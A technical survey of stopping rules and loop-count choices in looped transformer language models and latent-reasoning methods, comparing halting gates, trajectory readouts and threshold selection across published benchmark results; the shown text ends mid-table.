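| Fixed count | 4 | 67.5% |
| Gate after pretraining only | 2.5 | about 64% |
| Gate after the second stage | 2.5 | 66% |
| Stop when the hidden state changes little | 2 to 3 | 1 to 2 points below the tuned gate |

The tuned gate was the most accurate at every average number of loops. The untuned gate is less impressive than its developers suggest. Randomly running two or three loops for each question, with equal probability, would also average 2.5 loops and give about 63.6% accuracy. At that average, the gate had learned very little from pretraining alone about which questions needed the third loop. The second training stage added about two points, but the hidden-state rule nearly matched the tuned gate without any training.

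A multiple-choice test also doesn't show how stopping early may harm later tokens when a model writes text. Those tokens draw on the states of earlier ones through attention, but the gate's training target counts only the gain for each token's own prediction. Ouro's developers had the model solve grade-school maths problems while keeping the stored attention data from only one loop for each token it wrote. Accuracy stayed at 78.9% with the last loop's data but fell to 18.7% with the first loop's. They were trying to save memory, not testing early exits, but the result suggests that a token's state after one loop is poor context for later tokens.

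### Stopping when the trajectory settles

The hidden-state rule is a trajectory readout, a stopping signal computed from the model's successive states or predictions without a trained gate. Some readouts measure the model's confidence after a single loop, for example by the probability of the top answer, its lead over the second most likely answer, or the entropy of all the probabilities. Others measure change from one loop to the next, so the model must complete at least two loops before they can stop it.

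The KL rule is the best-known way to measure change between loops. *When Does Adaptive Halting Win?* describes a version from Geiping and colleagues that stops work on a token once the KL divergence between predictions from consecutive loops falls below 5 × 10⁻⁴. This limit is strict. If the model now gives two words a probability of 50% each, it stops only if those probabilities have moved by less than about 1.6 percentage points since the previous loop. The rule also adds computation, because the software must compute probabilities for the whole vocabulary after every loop.

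Comparing hidden states avoids that cost. Pappone, Crisostomi and Rodolà (2025), in *Two-Scale Latent Dynamics for Recurrent-Depth Transformers*, trained a 12-layer model with three looped regions and measured each loop's step, meaning the change Δ_k that it makes to the hidden state. The steps became much shorter within five to ten loops. But successive steps still pointed in different directions, typically 50 to 60 degrees apart, so the state moved in something like a spiral. Pappone and colleagues argue that a rule based on step length can go wrong here, because the length may level off while the direction keeps changing. They use the difference between successive steps instead,

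a_k = ‖Δ_k − Δ_(k−1)‖

and stop when a_k has been below a threshold twice in a row.

Raising this threshold from 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻² cut the time per token from about 580 to 360 milliseconds and barely changed prediction quality. The KL rule also preserved quality but was slower, and the step-length rule lost quality at thresholds above 10⁻³.

The spiral does not fully explain this result. If two successive steps have equal length and are 60 degrees apart, the difference between them has that same length, so on a steady spiral a_k is as large as the step itself. If the steps are still shrinking, a_k is larger than the latest step. At the same threshold, the new rule may simply stop later than the step-length rule, especially since it requires two low readings. Pappone and colleagues tested it on one small model and compared the rules at equal thresholds rather than at equal numbers of loops.

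### How a gate can harm the states it chooses between

Ouro's pretraining uses the gate's probabilities both to choose a stopping point and to weight each loop's error in the loss. Popescu, Sáez de Ocáriz Borde and Liò (2026), in *Adaptive Depth in Looped Transformers*, argue that this makes failures hard to diagnose. If a gated model does badly, the gate may be stopping at the wrong loop, or its weighting may have produced poor states at every loop.

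To separate the two, they trained small models with up to six loops on MANO, a task of evaluating arithmetic expressions modulo 23 with up to ten operations. Some models had a gate and were trained with a PonderNet-style loss. The others had no gate and were trained with a fixed weight on each loop's error, either equal for all loops or falling geometrically. These models stopped looping once the top answer's lead over the runner-up passed a threshold.

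| Training | Loops needed for 95% accuracy | Loops needed for 98% accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Equal fixed weights, no gate | 2.19 | 2.66 |
| Linear gate, uniform prior | 4.49 | 4.49 |
| Geometric fixed weights, no gate | 1.38 | 1.50 |
| Linear gate, geometric prior | 2.80 | Not reached |

A larger, two-layer gate did not close the gap. Popescu and colleagues then froze the trained models and fitted new gates to them. The new gates stopped early with little loss of accuracy on models trained with fixed weights, but did no better than the original gates on models trained jointly with a gate. The main problem was therefore the hidden states that joint training had produced.

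Geometric weights beat equal ones here, whereas Ouro worked better with a uniform prior. The two results are compatible because, without a gate, training can't shift the weights further towards the first loops. A mild preference for early loops therefore makes their answers useful while leaving enough weight on the later ones. Steeper geometric weights did harm the later loops on MANO.

On Ouro itself, Popescu and colleagues could change only the stopping rule. They compared the gate with the best simple readout on six benchmarks and both model sizes, choosing settings on one set of questions and testing them on another. The readout was more accurate in five of the 12 comparisons and used fewer loops in seven, including three where it was also more accurate. The gate was more accurate with fewer loops in two comparisons, and in a third it matched the readout's accuracy with fewer loops, so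 the overall result is close to a draw. Simple readouts can therefore often replace the gate, but the best one varied between benchmarks, so an operator has to find out which one suits the task.

Skipping loops can save time. Popescu and colleagues estimate that Ouro's gate makes the smaller model 1.24 to 1.58 times as fast on one consumer graphics card. In the tiny MANO models, cutting the average from six loops to 1.26 made the model only 1.36 times as fast, because the loops were a small part of the running time. A hidden-state readout that stopped after 5.8 loops on average made the model slower than it was without a stopping rule.

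### A winner that changes with the selection rule

*When Does Adaptive Halting Win?* tests whether the way each method's threshold is chosen decides the result of such comparisons. It leaves the smaller Ouro model unchanged and adds a probe (a simple statistical model) for each of the first three loops. Each probe estimates the chance that Ouro has reached its settling loop, after which its answer no longer changes. The probe's inputs include Ouro's confidence, the entropy of its predictions and the running total from its own gate.

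The author chose the thresholds on development questions, then tested them once on a sealed set of 8,517 questions. Of these, 4,750 came from three multiple-choice benchmarks also used in development (OpenBookQA, CommonsenseQA and HellaSwag). The rest came from two benchmarks not used in development. Each method made one stopping decision per question.

Thresholds were selected under two rules. Under the looser rule, a threshold qualified if it lowered accuracy on the development questions by at most one percentage point compared with running all four loops. The stricter rule also required the upper 95% bound on that loss, estimated by resampling the questions, to be at most one point. Under both rules, the selected threshold was the qualifying one that saved the most loops.

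| Selection rule | Loops saved by the probe | Loops saved by Ouro's gate | Difference as a fraction of all loops (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looser | 33.7% | 35.9% | −0.022 (−0.026 to −0.018) |
| Stricter | 23.9% | 18.6% | +0.053 (+0.049 to +0.057) |

The probe's lead of 0.053 is about a fifth of a loop per question, and most of it came from CommonsenseQA. Under the stricter rule, the probe lost an average of 0.39 points of accuracy and the gate 0.08, so the probe used more of the loss the rule allowed. The gate's win under the looser rule is also doubtful, because five of the six combinations of method and benchmark exceeded the one-point limit on the test.

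Part of the reversal may come from the stricter rule's upper bound on the loss, which rises with the number of changed results even when the net loss stays the same. Suppose stopping early on 1,000 questions turns 12 right answers wrong and eight wrong answers right. The net loss is 0.4 points, but the upper bound is about 1.1 points and the threshold fails. If stopping early instead turns four right answers wrong and no wrong answers right, the net loss is still 0.4 points, but the bound is about 0.7 and the threshold passes. In a follow-up on development data, with both methods saving 20% of the loops, the probe changed 1.3 results per 100 questions and the gate changed 3.3. This can't be the whole explanation, because the KL readout changed more results than the gate and still did well under the stricter rule.

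Untrained KL in fact did as well as the probe as far as this test can tell. It saved 23.8% of the loops, and the probe's advantage was 0.00125, with an interval from −0.0041 to +0.0065. The author does not claim that the two are equivalent and chose to emphasise this comparison only after seeing the results. Still, the interval leaves little room for a benefit that would justify training a probe. The other readouts saved between 14.9% and 17.9%. (All these savings are estimates from stored runs at full depth, since Ouro's released code runs every loop regardless of the gate.)

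### Training the decision on other targets

Ouro's second stage trains the gate to respond to the gain from the loop that has just run. *RecurTrace* (Wang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) instead uses a target that covers all remaining loops. It freezes the weights of a pretrained Qwen3 model, repeats three of its middle layers and adds an attention module that gives each loop access to the states of up to three earlier loops. After each loop, a halting head outputs the probability that another loop would help. During training, the head's target is to continue if any later loop lowers the error by more than a set margin. If the errors after four successive loops are 1.0, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.6, and the margin is below 0.3, the target after the third loop is to continue, whereas Ouro's leans towards stopping because the third loop brought no gain.

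Wang and colleagues compared stopping methods on 2,400 maths questions from the MathQA test set, using the same looped version of a model with 1.7 billion parameters.

| Method | Average loops | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed count | 1 | 50.0% |
| Fixed count | 2 | 54.7% |
| Fixed count | 8 | 53.6% |
| ACT or PonderNet | 1.00 | 50.0% |
| ACT or PonderNet, at least two loops | 2.00 | 54.7% |
| Threshold on the top answer's lead | 5.63 | 54.1% |
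| Target based on wrong predictions | 2.12 | 55.7% |
| RecurTrace | 2.04 | 56.9% |

RecurTrace scored 2.2 points higher than two fixed loops with almost the same computation. But Wang and colleagues set a minimum of two loops, and without it the head mostly stopped too early, after one loop.

The minimum also makes the size of the gain surprising. If every question ran at least two loops and the average was 2.04, at most about 100 of the 2,400 questions ran longer. Yet RecurTrace answered 53 more questions correctly than two fixed loops did. The head must have been very precise in selecting the questions that needed more computation, so the result should be replicated on other data. It did hold for all three trained versions of the model.

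The target based on wrong predictions comes from Think-at-Hard, which Wang and colleagues describe as looping again only on tokens that the model gets wrong after one pass. Another loop won't necessarily correct a wrong prediction, which may be why RecurTrace scored 1.2 points higher.

Two other designs, Mixture-of-Recursions and AdaPonderLM (Song and colleagues, 2026), set the depth of each token and train the stopping mechanism with the model. Mixture-of-Recursions trains its routers from scratch. AdaPonderLM is closer to ACT because it has a gate at every loop and a penalty on computation. Popescu and colleagues tested neither design, but their objection to joint training could apply to both, because the stopping mechanism affects which states the model learns to produce.

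### Choosing the depth before or during the loops

All the gates and readouts described so far make a new decision after each loop. A model could also choose the number of loops in advance, which would let an operator plan the computation before it starts. In *Understanding Dynamic Compute Allocation in Recurrent Transformers*, Moosa, Lohit and colleagues built both versions of a looped model called ANIRA. ANIRA-E chooses the depth early, while ANIRA-O chooses it online, as the loops run. Their loss combines prediction error with a KL term that encourages early exits.

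Nobody has a direct measure of how much computation a token of ordinary text requires, so the first experiments used synthetic tasks whose complexity could be counted. For MANO, the count was the number of operations in each expression. For BREVO, which asks the model to list the nodes of a graph in an order consistent with the direction of its arrows, it was the number of nodes. On both tasks, the models used more loops on more complex problems. The two versions learned very different policies, and the online version used fewer loops. During training, the models learned easy problems before hard ones and reduced their computation only later.

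This pattern disappeared when Moosa and colleagues moved to maths word problems. They added each kind of decision to a looped version of Llama 3.2, trained it on another five billion tokens of mathematical text and tested it on GSM-Symbolic, a set of grade-school problems. The models could save computation, but the number of loops was not correlated with the complexity of the problem.

The model may still have used its loops well despite the lack of correlation. A model that writes out its working can use more tokens on a longer problem without needing more loops for each token, so the number of steps in the problem may be a poor guide to the computation each token needs. But an operator cannot assume that a policy that gives more loops to harder arithmetic expressions will also give more loops to harder word problems.

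How well a readout tracks difficulty also depends on the signal it uses. On MANO, Popescu and colleagues found that the entropy of the predictions ranked problems almost perfectly by number of operations. With equal training weights, the correlation was 1.00 for entropy and 0.35 for movement of the hidden state, and the correlation for movement varied widely between training runs. The hidden state can apparently keep moving for reasons unrelated to a problem's difficulty.

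### What the operator controls by moving a threshold

Raising Ouro's q or lowering a KL threshold makes the model run at least as many loops as before on every input. This increases the average but does not set the number for any one question. To control that number, the operator needs a maximum, a minimum or both. Changing the threshold also leaves the hidden states and the gate's outputs unchanged, so it cannot correct a gate that assigns a hard question a high probability of stopping.

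The average number of loops at a given threshold depends on the questions. *When Does Adaptive Halting Win?* tested each method at a single threshold on PIQA and Social IQa, the two benchmarks outside the development data. With q at 0.386, Ouro's gate saved 12.6% of the loops on PIQA and 2.8% on Social IQa. The probe saved 31% on PIQA and 48% on Social IQa.

The loss of accuracy depends on how many questions stop at each loop and how often stopping there turns a right answer wrong. Both can change with the data. On PIQA, the probe stopped 24% of questions after two loops and lost 0.71 points of accuracy, within its one-point limit. On Social IQa, the same threshold stopped 92% of questions after two loops, and accuracy fell 3.26 points, from 43.3% to 40.1%. The paper does not explain the failure. A probe that learned from one set of benchmarks when answers settle may misjudge it on another,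 and the threshold cannot detect the mistake. The gate stayed within the limit on both benchmarks, but on Social IQa it did so by rarely stopping early.

Untrained readouts also need recalibration for each task. Under the stricter selection rule, the best KL threshold was 3.5 × 10⁻³ for OpenBookQA, 3.7 × 10⁻² for CommonsenseQA and 2.7 × 10⁻⁴ for HellaSwag. For two equally likely answers, these thresholds would allow probability shifts of about 4, 13 and 1 percentage points between loops. The CommonsenseQA threshold is more than 100 times as loose as the HellaSwag one, so using it on HellaSwag could stop the model while its answers were still changing.

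A threshold can also fail on new questions from the same benchmark. For each method and benchmark, the author chose among as many as 204 combinations of threshold and maximum depth. Picking the one that saves the most while just meeting the limit favours settings that did well by chance on the development questions. Under the looser rule, the setting chosen for Ouro's gate on OpenBookQA lost 0.98 points in development and 1.57 on the test. The stricter rule leaves a margin for this, and all the settings it chose for the probe and the gate stayed within one point on the three main benchmarks.

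Some methods choose an exit threshold with a formal guarantee. Fast yet Safe (Jazbec and colleagues, 2024), for example, keeps the loss within a limit with a chosen probability, provided that the calibration questions come from the same distribution as the questions the model meets in use. The guarantee therefore does not cover the change from one benchmark to another that caused the failure on Social IQa.

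Checking that early stopping lowers accuracy by no more than one point also takes more data than many benchmarks have. Suppose stopping early changes whether the model is right on 5% of questions, with equal gains and losses. With 1,000 questions, the upper 95% confidence bound on the accuracy loss would still be about 1.2 points. Lowering that bound to one point would take roughly 1,350 questions, or 2,700 if stopping early changed 10% of the results. An operator would also need a new sample for each kind of task.

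## Setting the number of loops from outside at test time

An operator can also skip the threshold and run the shared block T times for every token, so that T fixes the computation per token. Whether more loops give better answers depends on how the designer trained the block.

### How Huginn learned to run at many depths

Geiping and colleagues trained Huginn, which has 3.5 billion parameters, on about 800 billion tokens. For each prediction it computes

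e = P(x)

s_0 = random noise

s_i = R(e, s_(i−1)), for i from 1 to T

prediction = C(s_T)

where x is the text so far, P is the prelude, R is the looped core and C is the coda.

The core receives the encoded input e at every loop, along with the state from the previous loop. Geiping and colleagues compare this with gradient descent, which uses its data at every step to compute the direction of the update. If the core received e only once, the result would depend entirely on the starting state, which they argue would make the process unstable. Starting from noise is also meant to reduce dependence on the starting state. The noise contains no information about the question, so training pushes the core towards states that depend on e. When Geiping and colleagues started the trained model from several different random states, it followed similar paths each time.

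The loop count varied during training. Each small batch got its own number τ, drawn from a normal distribution with mean log 32 − 1/8 and standard deviation 1/2, and its loop count was one plus a draw from a Poisson distribution with mean e^τ. The average is about 32 loops and the median about 29. By this formula, roughly 6% of draws exceed 64 loops, and about one in a thousand is four or fewer.

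Training on long runs would normally take a lot of memory, because calculating the gradient requires the intermediate results of every loop. Geiping and colleagues calculated gradients through only the last eight loops, however long the run, so in a 32-loop run only loops 25 to 32 contribute to the core's weight updates. The prelude is still trained, because its output enters each of those loops.

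None of this guaranteed that a model would use its loops. Geiping and colleagues abandoned two large training runs before the one that produced Huginn. In the first, the hidden states of all the tokens in a text became nearly identical. In the second, the model learned to ignore the state from the previous loop and predicted text equally well with one loop or 32, so running more loops would have used more compute without affecting the quality of its output. Changing the normalisation and lowering the learning rate fixed the problem.

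### Which tasks use the loops

Geiping and colleagues tested the finished model on multiple-choice benchmarks at several loop counts. The figures are percentages of correct answers.

| Benchmark | 1 loop | 4 loops | 8 loops | 16 loops | 32 loops |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SciQ (school science) | 47.1 | 80.0 | 92.1 | 93.9 | 93.5 |
| HellaSwag (how a passage continues) | 29.3 | 43.5 | 58.5 | 64.7 | 65.2 |
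| ARC-Challenge (harder science) | 24.1 | 28.0 | 35.2 | 37.7 | 38.2 |
| MMLU (academic and professional subjects) | 23.6 | 23.4 | 25.3 | 31.3 | 31.4 |
| WinoGrande (what a pronoun refers to) | 49.4 | 55.2 | 55.6 | 57.8 | 59.4 |

SciQ scores improve little after eight loops. On MMLU, where guessing gives 25%, eight loops are hardly better than none, and nearly all of the gain comes between eight and 16. Only WinoGrande improves by more than about a point between 16 and 32 loops. Scores at four loops may be poor partly because the model rarely trained with so few.

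Grade-school maths problems need more loops than science recall. With a single loop, Huginn solved none of the problems in GSM8K. *Late Entry in Looped Language Models* (2026) ran the same model on all 1,319 problems with more loops.

| Loops | Layers per token | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 36 | 26.7% |
| 16 | 68 | 38.2% |
| 32 | 132 | 39.1% |
| 64 | 260 | 39.7% |

Nearly nine-tenths of the improvement came from the first doubling of the loop count, although the paper calls this a clean scaling law. The last doubling added about eight correct answers, too few to distinguish from chance. The time per token did not level off. Speed fell by a factor of 7.1, from 78.6 tokens per second at eight loops to 11.1 at 64, while the number of layers per token rose by a factor of 7.2.

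In Geiping and colleagues' best GSM8K results, Huginn also wrote out its working, and the loops improved that working rather than replacing it.

The number of useful loops depends on the prompt as well as the task. On ARC-Challenge, accuracy levelled off after 8 to 12 loops when the prompt contained only the question. With one worked example, it levelled off at around 20 loops, and with 25 to 50 examples at around 32. Geiping and colleagues think the model uses the extra loops to draw more information from the examples.

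Simple facts, by contrast, appear in the hidden state almost at once. *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (2026) used a tool that translates intermediate states into words. For a prompt about the capital of "the country famous for sushi", Tokyo was the top reading by the second or third loop and stayed in the state through all 16. This helps explain why performance on recall tasks levels off early, although the tool may detect an answer before the model's coda can use it.

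### Running past the trained depth

A loop that always moves the state closer to the answer can run as many times as the operator likes. For example, in *Looped Transformers with Layer Normalization Provably Learn the Power Method* (2026), a one-layer transformer learned to do one step of the power method, which finds the main direction of variation in a dataset by repeatedly multiplying a vector by the same matrix. When the researchers looped the transformer up to 25 times, the error kept shrinking by a roughly constant factor per loop.

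Language models have no such guarantee. The effect of extra loops depends on whether the states approach a fixed point, a state h* that another loop leaves unchanged. Close to a fixed point, each loop multiplies the distance to it by roughly ρ in the long run, where ρ is the spectral radius of the loop's Jacobian, the matrix that describes how small changes in the input state change the output state. Ten loops cut the distance by a factor of about 1,000 if ρ = 0.5, but make it about 2.6 times as large if ρ = 1.1. If ρ is below one, extra loops near the fixed point are harmless, but they are useful only if the fixed point decodes to the right answer.

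Whether Huginn's states reach fixed points is disputed. Geiping and colleagues plotted the paths of individual tokens and found that many converged to a point, while others orbited or kept sliding in one direction, especially on key words and numbers. *Think Shallow, Solve Deep* (2026) followed 2,585 tokens across seven kinds of task and found that none settled. It classifies Huginn as a marginal case, in which normalisation keeps the length of the state fixed but doesn't stop the state from moving. One of Geiping and colleagues' plots is weaker evidence of convergence than it looks, because it measures each state's distance from the state after 128 loops, which has to reach zero at loop 128 even if the state would have kept moving.

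An operator can tolerate some movement in the state, as long as the coda still decodes it to the same word. This may be why Huginn's accuracy on GSM8K stayed level between 32 and 64 loops. *Think Shallow, Solve Deep* nevertheless treats Huginn's behaviour at high loop counts as a fault, and trains a small add-on to the core to correct it. The add-on pulls the states after 16 to 128 loops towards the model's own state after eight, so training it requires no correct answers. This should make deep runs safe, but presumably by making them resemble an eight-loop run. That would be a drawback on GSM8K, where accuracy was 11 points higher with 16 loops than with eight.

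Ouro was trained with four loops and does much worse when an operator runs it with more. *Stabilizing Recurrent Dynamics for Test-Time Scalable Latent Reasoning in Looped Language Models* (Yang, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested three versions of the 1.4-billion-parameter model on five maths benchmarks: the original, a copy with ordinary further training on maths, and a copy trained with the paper's own method, STARS. The table gives average accuracy.

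| Model | 2 loops | 4 loops | 8 loops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ouro as released | 64.5% | 67.4% | 55.1% |
| With ordinary further training | 65.3% | 70.5% | 53.0% |
| With STARS | 66.9% | 74.2% | 65.6% |

The released model scored 12 points lower with eight loops than with four. Ordinary further training raised its peak score but made the score drop more steeply past the peak. More loops did not always help even within the trained range. On SVAMP, a set of short word problems, the released model got 81.7% right with two loops and 75.7% with four.

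Other models decline more gently when run for more loops than they were trained with. In *SanSi* (2026), a looped model for decision tasks trained with four loops fell from 70.8% at four loops to 69.6% at eight, and a version trained with eight fell from 72.0% at eight to 70.1% at 16. On chains of statements longer than those in training, scores were 72.7% with 16 loops and 72.6% with eight, so the extra loops did not help with deeper problems. *Learning to Extrapolate in Depth with Looped Transformers* (2026), which studies whether paths connect points in a network, uses the term "extrapolation window" for the range in which additional loops help, and finds that this range can be finite.

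### Drift and bad fixed points

Yang and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer to add four-digit numbers using four loops, then ran it with more loops to find out why the extra ones do harm. They built 12 versions that differed in the type and position of normalisation, the operation that rescales a vector to a standard size. The position of normalisation determined how the model failed, while the type hardly mattered.

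In one group of designs, each layer computes x + f(norm(x)), where x is the running sum and f is the layer's transformation. This rescales the input to f but not the running sum, so the state keeps growing with every loop. These models stayed accurate for a while past four loops, then failed as their states drifted outside the range that the layer had learned to handle. The other group computes norm(x + f(norm(x))) or something close to it, which keeps the state bounded. The states in these models settled at fixed points that gave wrong answers, and accuracy fell sooner than in the first group.

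Adding a prelude and a coda, or penalising the distance between successive states, made almost no difference to either group. Varying the loop count during training helped the most. Models in the first group trained this way stayed accurate far beyond the loop counts used in training, although their states still drifted. Huginn rescales its running sum and was trained with varied loop counts, which is consistent with its long plateau.

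STARS combines varied loop counts with a penalty on ρ. Computing ρ exactly would take far too much computation for a large model, so Yang and colleagues take a random vector, measure how much one loop's Jacobian stretches it, and penalise the square of the result. STARS reached 100% accuracy on addition at every loop count they tried.

On Ouro, STARS only reduced the drop in score between four and eight loops from 12 points to about nine, and eight loops still scored lower than two, although its training had sampled counts of up to 16, with a median between five and six. Brief further training at varied depths may not undo what a model learned in pretraining at one depth. For an operator, the practical limit is the loop count at which accuracy peaks in a test, which can be well below the largest count included in training.

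### Parcae and the plateau near the trained mean

Prairie, Novack and colleagues (2026), in *Parcae*, looked for the cause of instability during training in the way a model combines its old state with the input. Leaving out the attention and feedforward parts, they reduce each loop to

h_(t+1) = A·h_t + B·e

Suppose h and e are single numbers, B and e both equal 1, and h starts at zero. With A = 0.9, the state settles near 10. With A = 1.1, it passes 200 after 32 loops and 4,400 after 64. In a real model A is a matrix, and the size of its largest eigenvalue determines whether the state settles or keeps growing. A model that adds the input to the state has A equal to the identity matrix, so this value is 1, the borderline between the two outcomes. Huginn's design puts no constraint on the A learned in training. In Prairie and colleagues' experiments, the runs that diverged were those in which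 the value had reached 1 or more.

Parcae rules that out by construction. Its A is diagonal, and each entry has the form exp(−Δ·exp(a)), which lies between 0 and 1 whatever value of a the model learns. Parcae trained successfully at all five learning rates tested, whereas a model with Huginn's normalisation trained successfully only at the two lowest. The guarantee covers only the simplified equation, so the evidence that it carries over to the full network comes from these experiments.

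Prairie and colleagues then trained models with average loop counts μ between 2 and 12 and tested them with up to 24 loops. This formula closely fits the prediction error:

loss(T) = floor + Z · exp(−z·T/μ)

Z and z are constants fitted to the measurements, and the floor is the loss that the model would reach with unlimited loops. T appears only as a fraction of μ, so the loss depends on how much of its usual training depth the model runs. If z = 5, for example, running half the trained average number of loops leaves 8% of the removable loss. Running the full average leaves 0.7%, which is the most that additional loops could remove.

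In Parcae models of four sizes, up to 1.3 billion parameters, the gains levelled off near the average number of loops used in training but did not reverse as Ouro's do. Parcae was trained at varied depths from the beginning, which probably accounts for much of the difference. The choice of test may also contribute, since Prairie and colleagues measured prediction error on ordinary text, while Yang and colleagues measured maths accuracy, where a single token error can make the whole answer wrong.

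Training at greater depth lowers the loss floor but makes low loop counts less useful. According to the formula, a model trained with an average of 12 loops needs six loops to make the same proportion of its progress that a model trained with an average of four makes in two. The way loop counts are sampled during training also affects performance at low counts. When Prairie and colleagues drew a separate count for each text in a batch instead of one for the whole batch, the loss at one loop fell from 8.99 to 3.38, while the loss at eight loops, the training average, barely changed.

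### Telling the model how many loops it will get

Huginn's core does not receive T, the planned number of loops, as an input, so its first eight loops are the same whether the operator plans eight or 32. *LoopFormer* (Ciccone, Taati and Jeddi, 2026) gives each loop two extra inputs so that the model can adapt to a short run from the start.

One approach represents a run as the interval from time 0 to time 1. The operator chooses the number of loops, up to the maximum used in training, and a step size for each loop, with the sizes adding up to one. Each loop receives the current time t and its step size Δ. For example, the third loop has t = 0.25 and Δ = 0.125 in a run of eight equal steps, but t = 0.5 and Δ = 0.25 in a run of four. Small networks convert these two numbers into settings that rescale the normalised vectors and control how much each attention and feedforward part adds to the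 running sum. The same weights can therefore make larger changes per loop in a short run than in a long one.

For each training batch, LoopFormer does one run with all L loops and another with a random smaller number. The loss is

loss = (error of the full run) + 0.1 · (error of the short run) + 0.1 · (difference between their results)

The last term pulls only the short run towards the full one, so the full run's result doesn't get worse to make the two easier to match.

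The main test used a block of three layers with up to eight loops. The simplest comparison model has the same block and learns to exit early, but lacks the time and step inputs. The plain transformers have as many separate layers as the looped models execute. Each cell gives perplexity on a large text collection (lower is better), then average accuracy on ten language tasks.

| Layers executed per token | LoopFormer | Simple early exit | Plain transformer |
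|---|---|---|---|
| 24 (8 loops) | 10.28 / 44.8% | 11.60 / 42.9% | 9.49 / 45.3% |
| 12 (4 loops) | 11.12 / 43.7% | 11.66 / 42.6% | 9.98 / 44.9% |
| 6 (2 loops) | 14.30 / 40.4% | 12.61 / 41.0% | 11.13 / 42.7% |

LoopFormer beats simple early exit at eight and four loops but loses on both measures at two. This qualifies Ciccone and colleagues' claim that LoopFormer scales smoothly and consistently outperforms other looped models. They also measured hidden states and found that the early-exit model's hardly changed from one loop to the next, while LoopFormer's kept developing. This may explain why the early-exit model gained almost nothing from its last four loops.

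Two versions of early exit with more elaborate training did worse than LoopFormer at all three depths. One used the time input and the same matching loss but not the step size input, and its perplexity at two loops was 15.79. The step size input seems to help in short runs, though it doesn't make LoopFormer the best choice there.

LoopFormer requires a schedule of step sizes as well as a loop count. Ciccone and colleagues tried every way of dividing eight units of time among four loops. All of these runs used the same amount of compute, but their perplexities varied by about 1.4, more than the difference between running four equal loops and eight. The best schedules took large steps early and small ones late. An operator has to choose both the loop count and the schedule before the run begins, because the first loop depends on its step size. The design has no loop beyond time 1, so it does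 not address what happens past the trained maximum.

### Why large looped models use few loops

Huginn averaged 32 loops in training, Ouro ran four and Nanbeige4.2-3B runs two. Designers have kept the number low mainly because they could use the same computation for more parameters instead.

Training Huginn took about as much computation as training an ordinary transformer with 32 billion parameters. Geiping and colleagues compare it with one, OLMo-2-32B, after each had trained on 800 billion tokens. OLMo-2-32B scored 59.5% on MMLU, against 31.4% for Huginn, and 54.7% on ARC-Challenge, against 38.2%. Huginn was slightly ahead on GSM8K with written working, at 34.6% to 32.4% under the more lenient scoring, but its training data leaned heavily towards maths and code. Loops reuse the same weights, so they add no room to store facts.

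Later comparisons show the same division. *Closing the Loop* (2026) compared a looped model with an ordinary one that had 2.7 times as many parameters and used the same computation per token. Both were trained on the same data. The looped model scored within about a point of the larger model on maths and reading comprehension, but the larger model did better on knowledge and common sense and took less compute to train. The paper concludes that looping saves parameters but not training compute.

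Parcae's scores can be read the same way. With 770 million parameters, it scored 25.1 on a group of standard benchmarks, close to the 25.5 of an ordinary transformer with 1.3 billion. Because it repeats the middle third of its layers eight times, it executes about 3.3 times as many layers as it stores. By a rough count, it used 40% less memory for weights than the larger model but twice the arithmetic.

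Looping can help when the number of parameters is fixed, as it may be on a phone. Prairie and colleagues varied the training compute for a 140-million-parameter model and split it between loops and data. The best average number of loops rose from two at the smallest budget to ten at a budget 64 times as large. They also tested a 370-million-parameter model, and at one budget shared by both sizes, the smaller model did best with ten loops and the larger with six. At the two smallest budgets, however, the model without loops scored higher on the benchmarks. Loops helped most when a small model had already trained on a lot of data.

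In *Loop the Loopies!*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2026) found that their looped Loopie models beat ordinary transformers trained with the same compute at every scale they tested. Loopie models are mixtures of experts, which means their layers contain many sub-networks and each token uses only a few of them. This result conflicts with the conclusion of *Closing the Loop*, and the outcome may depend on the architecture and on how well the designers adapt training to the hardware.

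Adding loops can also destabilise training. *Simply Stabilizing the Loop via Fully Looped Transformer* (2026) trained separate models with three, six and nine loops. The standard looped design's average score fell from 41.7 with three loops to 37.3 with six, and training collapsed with nine. A modified design improved with each increase in loops and reached 43.4, so the instability may be easier to remove than the extra computation.

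*Nanbeige4.2-3B* (2026) reports that Nanbeige's developers chose two passes because these kept about 75% of a standard transformer's token efficiency while significantly increasing capacity. Even one repeat can strain small machines. *Nanbeige4.2-3B on Apple Silicon* (2026) notes that the second pass repeats the whole attention calculation over the prompt, and the computation required grows with the square of the prompt's length. On a laptop where the model shares memory with everything else, a long prompt can then exhaust that memory.

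If gains level off near the trained average, the designer has to spend training compute on any range of loop counts that the operator will find useful. Huginn can benefit from 16 or 32 loops because Geiping and colleagues trained it with an average of about 32 per token. A designer who trains with four leaves the operator about four useful settings. The operator can still run Ouro for eight loops, using compute for all eight, but on Yang and colleagues' maths tests its answers were worse with eight than with two. This gives some protection against someone later raising a low loop count, although STARS shows that further training can recover part of the lost performance.

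## Budgets for continuous thoughts and wordless tokens

A loop count applies to every token, so more loops increase the computation for each answer token. Continuous thoughts come between the question and the answer, and the model computes them only once. In a 16-layer model, six continuous thoughts add 6 × 16 = 96 layer applications, however long the answer is. If the answer has ten tokens, running the whole stack twice adds 160 for those tokens alone. Unlike a loop, each thought also adds a position to the sequence.

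### How Coconut's training fixes the number

Hao and colleagues train Coconut on questions with written solutions. At each stage, they remove one more written step and add c continuous thoughts. With c = 2, a three-step solution becomes two thoughts and two written steps, then four thoughts and one step, and finally six thoughts followed by the answer. The training schedule therefore sets the number of thoughts. This number doesn't measure how many steps the model takes internally, because the loss rewards thoughts for helping to predict the remaining text, not for reproducing the removed steps.

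The finished Coconut model normally uses the same number of continuous thoughts for every question. The software counts them and then switches the model back to text. A model that reasons in words can stop by producing an end marker as its next token, but Coconut can't do this in latent mode. Hao and colleagues leave the next-token probabilities undefined in that mode because a thought need not correspond to any word. The training loss also never compares stopping after four thoughts with stopping after six. To let the model stop on its own, a designer would have to add something like a halting gate and train it.

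Other methods keep the fixed count but train the thoughts differently. *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought* (2026) describes CODI as training a model to match some of its hidden states to those of a version that reasons in words. SIM-CoT adds a second network during training to recover a written step from each thought. *Rethinking Fixed-Horizon Latent Reasoning* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested models of all these kinds, most with a preset of six thoughts and one with ten.

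### What happens when the number varies

In *Dynamic K-Head*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran a one-billion-parameter CODI model, trained with six thoughts, on all 1,319 GSM8K problems at every budget K from zero to 12.

| Result | Problems |
|---|---|
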